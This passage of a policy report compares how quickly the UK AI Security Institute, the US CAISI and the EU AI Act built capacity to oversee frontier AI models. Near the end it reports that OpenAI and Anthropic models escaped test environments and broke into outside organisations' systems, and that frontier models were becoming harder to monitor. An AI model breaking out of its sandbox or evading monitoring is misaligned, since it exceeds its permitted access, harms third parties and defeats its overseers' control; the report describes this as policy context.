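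On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal behind the scenes, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). American developers could once again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). They could still refuse to share their models.

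The interruption lasted 17 days, counting from the first report of the request to the first report of its withdrawal. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched 40 days before the reversal, so the institute could no longer test it before release. The Straits Times did not mention whether the institute had since received the model.

Britain got its access back in under three weeks through ordinary diplomacy. The institute's reputation may well have helped, since the United States had something to lose by shutting out competent testers. But the White House had been able to cut off that access with just a request, because no law obliged Anthropic to share the model with the British.

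It is less clear that a British law would have prevented this. The Ada Lovelace Institute has suggested making access for testers a condition of doing business in the UK. But Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so Anthropic could have argued that it was not offering the model in Britain. Parliament could write a broader rule covering any developer that sells other models in the country, but a company might then face a legal duty to one government and a conflicting request or order from another. A law would strengthen Britain's position in such a dispute, but Britain could still lose.

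### More money, but still no powers

The institute's funding has continued to grow. On 24 October 2026, thirteen days after the reported reversal, HM Treasury promised it an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That is more than the Taskforce's initial funding.

The number of people this pays for is less clear. The August 2026 job advert calls the institute the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world but gives no headcount. The figure of more than 30 technical researchers dates from May 2024 and is a poor guide to the institute's current size, since it has tested many more models since then.

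Ministers have been much slower to give the institute legal authority. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, which they called a "critical step" towards the power and independence it needed. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give it statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark did not commit to doing so, and answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

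By August 2026 Narayan was willing to consider regulation forcing developers to submit to tests before deployment, if that seemed the best way to protect the public. In October, according to Butcher, he was preparing amendments to a cyber security bill, but these concerned critical infrastructure companies' duty to report AI-related breaches. In November 2026, two years after the institute's leaders had described the plan to put it on a statutory footing, it still could not compel a company to share a model.

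### How far up the ladder

The table applies the seven milestones to the institute, counting from the Taskforce's announcement in April 2023.

| Milestone | UK institute | Months from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Announcement | April 2023 | 0 |
| 2. Legal basis | Not reached; planned in November 2024 | – |
| 3. Leader, staff and budget | Chair in June 2023; 23 technical researchers by February 2024 | 2 to 10 |
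| 4. First published output | List of its tests in February 2024; first results in May 2024 | 10 to 13 |
| 5. Access to what it oversees | Testing unreleased models by February 2024; interrupted in autumn 2026 | 10 at most |
| 6. Power to compel | Not reached | – |
| 7. Survival | Still testing after the change of government in July 2024 | 15 |

The last figure depends on when an election happened to test the institute, so it doesn't measure speed. The institute has also continued testing under three leaders. Ilott moved to a senior post in its parent department in August 2025 (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). Beaumont succeeded him, and by September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete.

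Hogarth's claim is therefore partly right. Within a year the government had a team that could examine an unreleased frontier model, and the team had examined at least one. It took 13 months to publish any findings, and about 19 months before Ilott and Leung could describe regular work with several leading developers. That is still quick for a public body that began with one researcher. The second and sixth milestones remain unmet after 44 months. They depend on ministers and Parliament, so technical hiring alone cannot meet them.

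## Does capacity survive a change of government? The US institute

The UK institute came through the July 2024 election with little trouble, because the incoming government planned to strengthen it. The US institute faced a harder test in January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and began undoing his predecessor's AI policy. The institute kept its testers and its agreements with developers. Most of the damage came in 2026, when frontier models had become a national security concern and more senior officials took charge of them.

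### From announcement to first tests

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023, within days of Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, became its first director in February 2024. Congress gave it up to $10 million the following month. By comparison, the UK institute's initial funding was worth about $125 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists, although that was not an annual budget.

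In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. But they soon led to testing. The American and British institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October and published their results in November. The US institute took at most 11 months to test an unreleased model, compared with at most 10 for the British institute. It had far less money, but it could learn from a British team that had already been testing models for months.

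The institute also borrowed expertise from the rest of the government. With a budget of $10 million, it would have struggled to hire its own nuclear weapons experts. On 20 November 2024 it announced the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chaired. The first members included the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to lend specialists and equipment, develop tests together and jointly attack models to find weaknesses. The Taskforce outlasted the administration that created it, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies took part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

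### A new name and a narrower brief

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, and Kelly left in February 2025, but the institute stayed open. In June Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, re-established it as CAISI and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems as well as American ones. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it further tasks, including evaluating frontier models for national security risks and checking Chinese models for alignment with the Communist Party's positions.

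The institute published its first evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that September, and an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, later praised this work for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and exposing security weaknesses in DeepSeek's. The institute could run these tests without DeepSeek's cooperation because the company had released its models openly. The tests probably also helped the institute survive, since they gave an administration that disliked the language of AI safety its own reason to keep the testers.

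Work with American developers continued too. Anthropic said the renamed institute and its British counterpart had "materially improved" the security of its systems. On 5 May 2026 the institute announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). At that point the institute looked durable, with more agreements than under Biden and more agencies in its taskforce.

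But the institute was already having trouble keeping a director. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, who lasted four days, according to Transformer. The department said it had decided to go in another direction and had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. According to a Washington Post account relayed by MeriTalk, however, the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

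If the Post was right, the White House treated experience at a leading developer as a reason to reject a candidate. The UK institute had sought recruits with that experience, and its chief technology officer came from OpenAI.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor "in the coming weeks", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head and was still in that role sixteen weeks later.

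### An order that gave the work to others

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before release. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), he had rejected an earlier draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. That draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model, and the final version allowed up to 30.

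The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out three steps. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

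Agencies had until 2 July to issue new cyber-defence instructions and to form a clearinghouse that would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. They had until 1 August to finish the classified tests and the voluntary framework. The deadlines were very short, and the order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its next budget, and that it was unclear who would do technical work such as developing the tests.

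The institute already tested models before release, but the order doesn't mention it. The order lists NIST's director only among the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The new tests were also narrower, because they assessed only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might never count as covered.

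In the same report, published on 9 June, the Journal said that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out the order. The institute was expected to continue testing and to share its results within the government. Officials described the halt as a pause, but ABC News reported in November that the institute was still not publishing.

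There are good reasons to keep some results secret, as the UK institute does, but a blanket halt is harder to defend, especially for tests of Chinese models that anyone can download. Senator Budd, a member of the president's own party, argued in a letter of 26 June that open findings help other researchers, and asked the White House to let the institute publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He also wanted the NSA and the institute to work together. OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, had also called for a stronger institute.

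### Using powers that already existed

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration took two frontier models off the market in an afternoon. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was available to a much smaller group. At 1:15 p.m. officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both. At 5:21 p.m. the company learned that the government was imposing export controls, according to a New York Times report carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

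The government did not have to build anything first, because the Commerce Department already had legal power to require licences for sensitive technology and the law already set penalties. Lutnick only had to write a letter. In it, he told Anthropic that it must have a special licence to distribute the models anywhere in the world or share them with people who were not US citizens, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

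The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but these included people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Many customers had also built the models into their own software, so Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of everyone who used them indirectly. Instead, it switched the models off for all customers, which it could do because it still controlled access to them. If Anthropic had published the weights, the directive would have done little about the copies already in circulation.

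The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials appeared to be worried about one narrow jailbreak, essentially asking Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and said that other public models could find them too. The Commerce Department had reviewed and tested Fable itself without finding significant concerns, and the NSA had no part in the decision. According to several people familiar with the matter, the most influential warning came from Amazon's chief executive.

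The administration's supporters gave a different account. Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem and he had refused, though a person briefed on the conversations disputed this. There is a reasonable case for acting first in an emergency, because if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, each extra day of study would have given criminals another day to use it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

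Removing the restrictions took much longer than imposing them. Even the partial clearance of Mythos 5 took two weeks of talks, Fortune (2026) reported. The controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had added a new classifier, a program that screens requests for signs of misuse. The company said that the institute's researchers had tested the old and new versions of its safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their view correctly, the government's own specialists thought highly even of the original safeguards, whose weakness had supposedly justified the emergency.

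The directive also made later requests harder to refuse, because every developer now knew that the government could follow a request with an order on the same day. That same month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners at first, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before 12 June, though, so fear of export controls can't explain all of its cooperation.

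These episodes partly address the worry that governments can't keep up with AI. A government can stop a model within hours if one company controls it and a suitable legal power already exists. But acting quickly doesn't help officials find out whether they are stopping the right model. They need testers to find that out, and they must listen to what the testers tell them.

### A framework finished on time and kept private

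The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. If so, the framework took two months to build, among the shortest times for any instrument since 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would begin using it. An official told Axios that documents being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

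Staff from more than ten companies went to the White House the next day to review the text. By some accounts, they were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. So the framework may have met its deadline only as an unfinished text. Shortly before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to the White House asking for clear rules instead of ad hoc directives that kept changing.

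Anonymous sources revealed a few details. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download. The exemption had some justification, since these models were still less capable than the best closed ones, but no government can recall them. Only participating companies would see the terms, so American allies did not know whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. The British learned more in September, when Washington temporarily cut off their institute's early access to new models. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

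The NSA's director helps to set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it. Secrecy makes this double role more of a problem, because nobody outside can catch mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes using research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't depend on money from the developers. Liu accepts that another layer of review would take time. She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

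### Closer to the White House

A change in the institute's chain of command mattered more than its latest name, CAISSI. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. On 8 November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

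Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that the institute could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being close to the president. The institute's recent history gives the second view some support. In June it had limited independence, and its tests had little effect. Transformer attributed the decision on Mythos and Fable to a "war of influence" among advisers and business leaders. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the models could do, but he does not seem to have taken part in the decision. If his successor worked near the people who made it, they might find the test results harder to overlook.

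The UK institute also benefited from being close to power. Hogarth reported partly to the Prime Minister, and Leung is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. But the UK institute still publishes much of its work, so outsiders can compare its findings with what ministers do. The American officials would report to one of the men who told them to stop publishing. And because the new arrangement is informal, neither Congress nor the public can easily tell who is responsible if someone changes a finding. The move could well make the US institute more influential, but outsiders would have less reason to trust its findings.

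### Proposals to enlarge it

The US institute had about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The UK institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The difference may show in the results. When OpenAI and Anthropic described the testing of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, they listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found and none that the US institute had found. Some American findings may have stayed secret, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

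Most of the proposals would give the institute more money, and the bills in Congress would also give it a statutory basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June 2026, would write the institute's existing role into law. Some lawmakers wanted to add funding closer to the $100 million in a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, but a House rule capped the amount at $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the institute could do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

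The broader draft would move the institute out of NIST, though not out of the Commerce Department, and have it license private organisations to audit developers. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Some lawmakers have considered moving the institute to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote growth, which could conflict with safety.

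The most ambitious plan is the "CAISI+" memo from the Federation of American Scientists. Under this plan, the institute's director could warn the president directly of serious threats and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. Much of the cost comes from a secure computing facility. Some tests require a copy of a model's weights, which would make the facility a target for foreign spies, so it would have to withstand attacks by hostile states. The memo suggests that a few hundred advanced chips would be enough. The government would not begin building the facility until the second year, and full capacity would take 18 months or more.

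| Proposal | Money for the institute | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Position in 2026 | About $15 million a year | None; no statute |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Up to $20 million | Puts its existing role into law; orders a study of leaving NIST |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million | Moves it out of NIST; lets it license auditors |
| CAISI+ | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | Adds 80–150 technical staff, secure computing and a direct line to the president |

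By the summer the Great American AI Act had little chance of passing in that Congress, since most Democrats objected to how far the draft would override state AI laws. Bullock expects long quiet periods and then sudden activity after something frightening happens. The money may eventually come after such an event, but the CAISI+ timetable suggests that a secure facility funded during a crisis would not be ready in time to help with it.

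### What lasted

The table compares the institute at the end of the Biden administration with its position in the autumn of 2026.

| | January 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Elizabeth Kelly | Acting head only, since July |
| Agreements to test models | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well |
| Money from Congress | Up to $10 million a year | $10 million a year, plus the loan |
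| Results of tests | Published some | Not publishing |
| Basis in statute | None | None |

By the simplest measure, the institute lasted. It reached the seventh milestone in January 2025, 14 months after it was announced, and kept testing under a president who had rejected much of the policy behind it. Christiano was still its head of AI safety in the summer of 2026. Technical capacity seems to survive a change of government quite well when the staff stay and companies still find the tests useful.

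The institute's authority was much less durable, and it faced a harder test than the change of government. For its first 16 months under Trump, few senior officials seem to have cared much what a small office at NIST was doing. Once models such as Mythos made its subject important, several people with more power wanted to run the institute, and it had no legal protection against them. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to build institutions early and rely on them in a crisis, because a crisis is when others have most reason to take them over.

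A statute would help with part of this. Congress could fix the institute's budget, require it to publish its findings, and set out how a president may appoint or remove its director. Officials would then have to break or change the law to do what they did informally in 2026. Congress would find it much harder to give the institute influence by law. On 12 June the Commerce Department had test results from its own staff, but the administration acted on a warning from Amazon.

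## How fast can binding rules be made and kept? The EU AI Act

The European Commission can make a company hand over a model, which neither the British nor the American institute can do. The Commission's AI Office gained that power under the AI Act on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the Commission proposed the law. The proposal did not include the rules for general-purpose models, which took about half that time to become enforceable once they were added to the text.

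### Two build times

| Step | Date | Months from the proposal | Months from the draft model rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 | – |
| Draft rules for general-purpose models and an AI Office | November 2023 | 31 | 0 |
| Political agreement | December 2023 | 32 | Under 1 |
| Commission decision creates the AI Office | January 2024 | 33 | 2 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 | 8 |
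| Prohibitions apply | February 2025 | 45 | 14 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 | 20 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 | 32 |

The Act took 63 months from proposal to enforcement. Negotiators needed almost 32 of those months to reach a political agreement, and the EU needed about eight more to turn it into law. Legislators chose to make the remaining 24 months a waiting period so that companies and governments could prepare.

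The proposal regulated AI systems by their intended purpose, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, policing and medical devices. This approach suits a program that sorts job applications better than a model with many possible uses. General-purpose AI first entered the text through a proposed exemption in the Council, where member governments negotiate. In November 2021 its Slovenian presidency proposed that putting such a system on the market should not in itself trigger any of the Act's requirements, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). The French presidency that followed reversed this within six months. Its May 2022 text placed duties on general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes, as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) shows.

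The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, an analysis of the final text. The two bodies wanted to regulate different things. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that Parliament was the first to distinguish "foundation models" from general-purpose systems and wrote separate obligations for those models.

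On 28 November 2023, eight days before the final round of talks, the presidency of the Council of the EU sent member governments a note that merged the two approaches. Its draft gave every provider of a general-purpose model some basic duties, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. Providers of models that posed "systemic risks" would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. An AI Office inside the Commission would supervise them. Some details were still open in December, when one version of the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) had square brackets around some of the duties that would still apply to open-source models. Negotiators reached agreement on 9 December, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024).

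The second build time is about 51 months if counted from the French text to enforcement, 38 if counted from Parliament's vote and 32 if counted from the note of November 2023. The last count is the fairest, because only the November draft combined duties for models, a category for systemic risk, codes of practice and an AI Office. The note was marked for limited circulation, but counting from the public agreement 11 days later gives almost the same result.

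Lawmaking took only eight of those 32 months. During the second year of the waiting period, companies had duties but the Commission could not punish violations. If legislators had made the duties and the power to punish start on the same day in August 2025, the build time would have been 20 months. But the model rules had a head start, because negotiators added them to a bill that was already two and a half years old. A separate law would have needed its own proposal, committee work and votes.

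### What the law needs before it works

A regulation can be in force for years before anyone can apply it properly. The high-risk rules especially depend on technical standards and guidelines, which the companies had complained were missing. European standards bodies write these "harmonised standards", and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. The Commission writes the guidelines, for example on which systems count as high-risk.

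Besides the AI Office, the Act relies on national authorities, which supervise most AI systems. A Scientific Panel of independent experts advises both, and can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it thinks a model poses a systemic risk.

Much of this was late, as the table shows.

| Part | Due | What happened | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Published 10 July 2025 | 10 weeks |
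| National points of contact | 2 August 2025 | 8 of 27 countries had named one by March 2026 | At least 7 months for the other 19 |
| Scientific Panel | 2 August 2025 | Appointed 1 June 2026 | 10 months |
| Guidance on reporting serious incidents | August 2025 | Draft in September 2025; no final version by late July 2026 | At least 11 months |
| Standards for high-risk systems | In time for 2 August 2026 | Not ready | Legislators moved the rules instead |

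Most of these dates come from *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank. The Commission published its guidelines on the first prohibitions two days after the bans took effect. For high-risk systems, it had published only a draft by 19 May 2026, eleven weeks before the rules were originally due to take effect. It was still taking comments ten days before that original deadline, so a company unsure whether its product was high-risk would have had no final answer in time.

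The Scientific Panel was late mainly because the Commission recruited slowly. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, noted that the panel's official starting date passed while the Commission was still looking for members. The Commission made the appointments almost nine months after applications closed on 14 September 2025, and announced them in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It had to pick 60 experts, with no more than three from any country and a preference for the under-represented gender among equally qualified candidates, according to the Commission's page on the panel. Hogarth announced an advisory board within 11 weeks of arriving at the UK Taskforce, but he could simply ask the people he wanted.

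The Commission had even less control over the national authorities, since each government appoints its own. The figure of eight countries comes from Parliament's research service, as reported by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for Yicai. In late July the Future of Privacy Forum also listed eight, though three of those still awaited a final national decision. Almost a year after the deadline, then, most EU countries had not yet told the Commission which authority to contact.

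The AI Office was better prepared. Before its powers began, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures to a member of Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the expertise to enforce the rules after the revelations about Anthropic's Mythos. The safety unit was somewhat larger than the UK institute's technical team had been two years earlier, in May 2024. The Commission did not announce the office's lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, until the end of July 2026, when the office was two and a half years old.

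### The Omnibus

In September 2025 Virkkunen said she opposed delaying the Act and wanted the standards and national authorities to be ready on time. The Commission was already considering whether to "stop the clock", as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later it proposed the Omnibus, part of a wider package to cut paperwork and make European companies more competitive.

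Parliament and the Council then had to finish before 2 August 2026, when the main high-risk rules would otherwise start. In mid-April they were still some way apart. The Council of the EU (2026) asked member governments to be flexible on five topics:

- new prohibitions
- safety components in products
- the division of work between the AI Office and national authorities
- a six-month grace period for marking AI-generated content
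- the deadline for national "sandboxes", where companies can try out systems under supervision

The new dates for high-risk systems were not on this list, which suggests that postponement itself was no longer the main dispute.

The two sides agreed in May. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Until at least May, any company that took the original date seriously had to decide whether to pay for compliance with rules that might not apply for another year or more.

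The Omnibus moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. It moved the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, machinery and toys, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. If legislators keep the new dates, the first group of rules will apply 79 months after the Commission proposed them, and the second group 87 months after.

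Several other changes eased the requirements on companies. The original Act required them to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, and they now only have to support staff in learning about it. Firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million can use simpler paperwork that was previously only for smaller firms. Providers of systems already on the market got four extra months, until December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

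But the Omnibus also tightened parts of the Act. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also extended the AI Office's responsibilities to many systems built on general-purpose models and to AI within very large online platforms. According to a Mondaq article, the new powers resemble those of competition regulators. The office can carry out inspections, accept binding promises from companies and impose recurring penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. The Omnibus left the schedule for general-purpose model duties unchanged.

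The EU passed the Omnibus in between eight and nine months, compared with 39 months for the original Act. But changing a date is far easier than designing a system of regulation, and everyone involved faced the same deadline. The new ban is a better sign of how fast the EU can act. Negotiators were still discussing it in April 2026, and it applied from 2 December. A narrow prohibition needs little else in place, because companies can understand it without waiting for a standard.

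### Was the law hasty, or did its opponents win a delay?

Supporters of the postponement can point out that the EU met neither of Virkkunen's own conditions for keeping the timetable, which were ready standards and working national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum says that late standards and the need for more guidance became central to the negotiations and shaped the decision to postpone. These delays support the complaint that legislators had set the dates too early.

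The delay to the high-risk rules doesn't show that legislators drafted the law too quickly. Those rules had been in the text since April 2021 and went through the whole negotiation, while the model rules, which took their final shape within a few weeks in late 2023, started on time. The high-risk rules seem to have slipped because more people had to act before they could work. The model rules depended mostly on the Commission, which could publish a code and guidelines itself and hire its own staff, but the high-risk rules also depended on standards bodies and 27 governments.

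There is also good evidence that industry pressure mattered. In the summer of 2025, American and European business leaders called for a delay, which the Commission at first refused. Virkkunen still opposed one in September, although she must have known by then that the standards were in trouble. By November the Commission had changed its position. Late standards can't explain why the Omnibus also weakened the duty to ensure staff know enough about AI, or why it reduced paperwork for medium-sized firms. The Future of Privacy Forum connects these changes to the Commission's push for competitiveness.

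The companies had asked for a two-year delay, and for the model rules to be postponed too. They got a delay of at most 16 months, which didn't cover the model rules.

This also suggests that foreign governments weren't the main cause of the delay. The most capable models come from American companies, so a delay meant to satisfy the US government would probably have covered the rules for those models. The EU kept those rules and gave the AI Office more power over the largest online platforms. American objections may still have made the Commission more willing to postpone something, but there is little sign that they affected which rules it postponed.

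The two explanations are largely compatible. Missing standards made some delay difficult to refuse, and lobbying probably affected how readily the Commission gave in and what else it offered. The remedy for missing standards would be to start work on them earlier, or to have each rule take effect a set time after its standard is finished. The Omnibus instead fixed dates in advance again. The Commission now has until August 2027 to publish its guidelines on high-risk systems, four months before the first rules for those systems apply. If it uses all that time and the standards are late again, companies could ask for a second postponement with much the same arguments.

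### What the AI Office has done with its powers

From August 2025 the AI Office received information from the main developers and held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these dialogues as the preferred first step, which will continue after August 2026. If they fail, the office can demand documents or access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, adds that models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Companies at the frontier have replaced most of those models, so the later deadline exempts very little there.

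The office's powers began amid a series of AI security incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

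The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after it gained the power to do so, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then. The office asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Companies must answer. If one doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

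The Commission's language was soon much tougher than its actions. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that on 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. By mid-October the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-outs, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the office asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

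In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" so far and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In June Washington had taken two models off the market within about four hours, while the Commission was still asking questions after four months. But the Commission was acting under a published law, and the companies had a chance to answer before it decided anything.

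Cases may take a long time. In October, some of the Commission's procedural rules were still in draft. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years. A decision several years after an incident might still deter companies, but it would come too late to affect the model involved.

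Several civil society groups and members of Parliament doubt that the EU can check what companies tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, they pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office can now demand access to a model for this purpose, but it would need enough skilled testers to use that access.

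The Act's scope is also disputed. The draft of November 2023 excluded "research, development, and prototyping activities" before a model's release, and the Act has an exemption for research. Both sets of break-outs happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans, however, told Bloomberg that the break-outs could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would need an amendment to regulate the stage when the break-outs occurred, and even the Omnibus took more than eight months.

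## Does drafting rules with industry save time? The EU codes of practice

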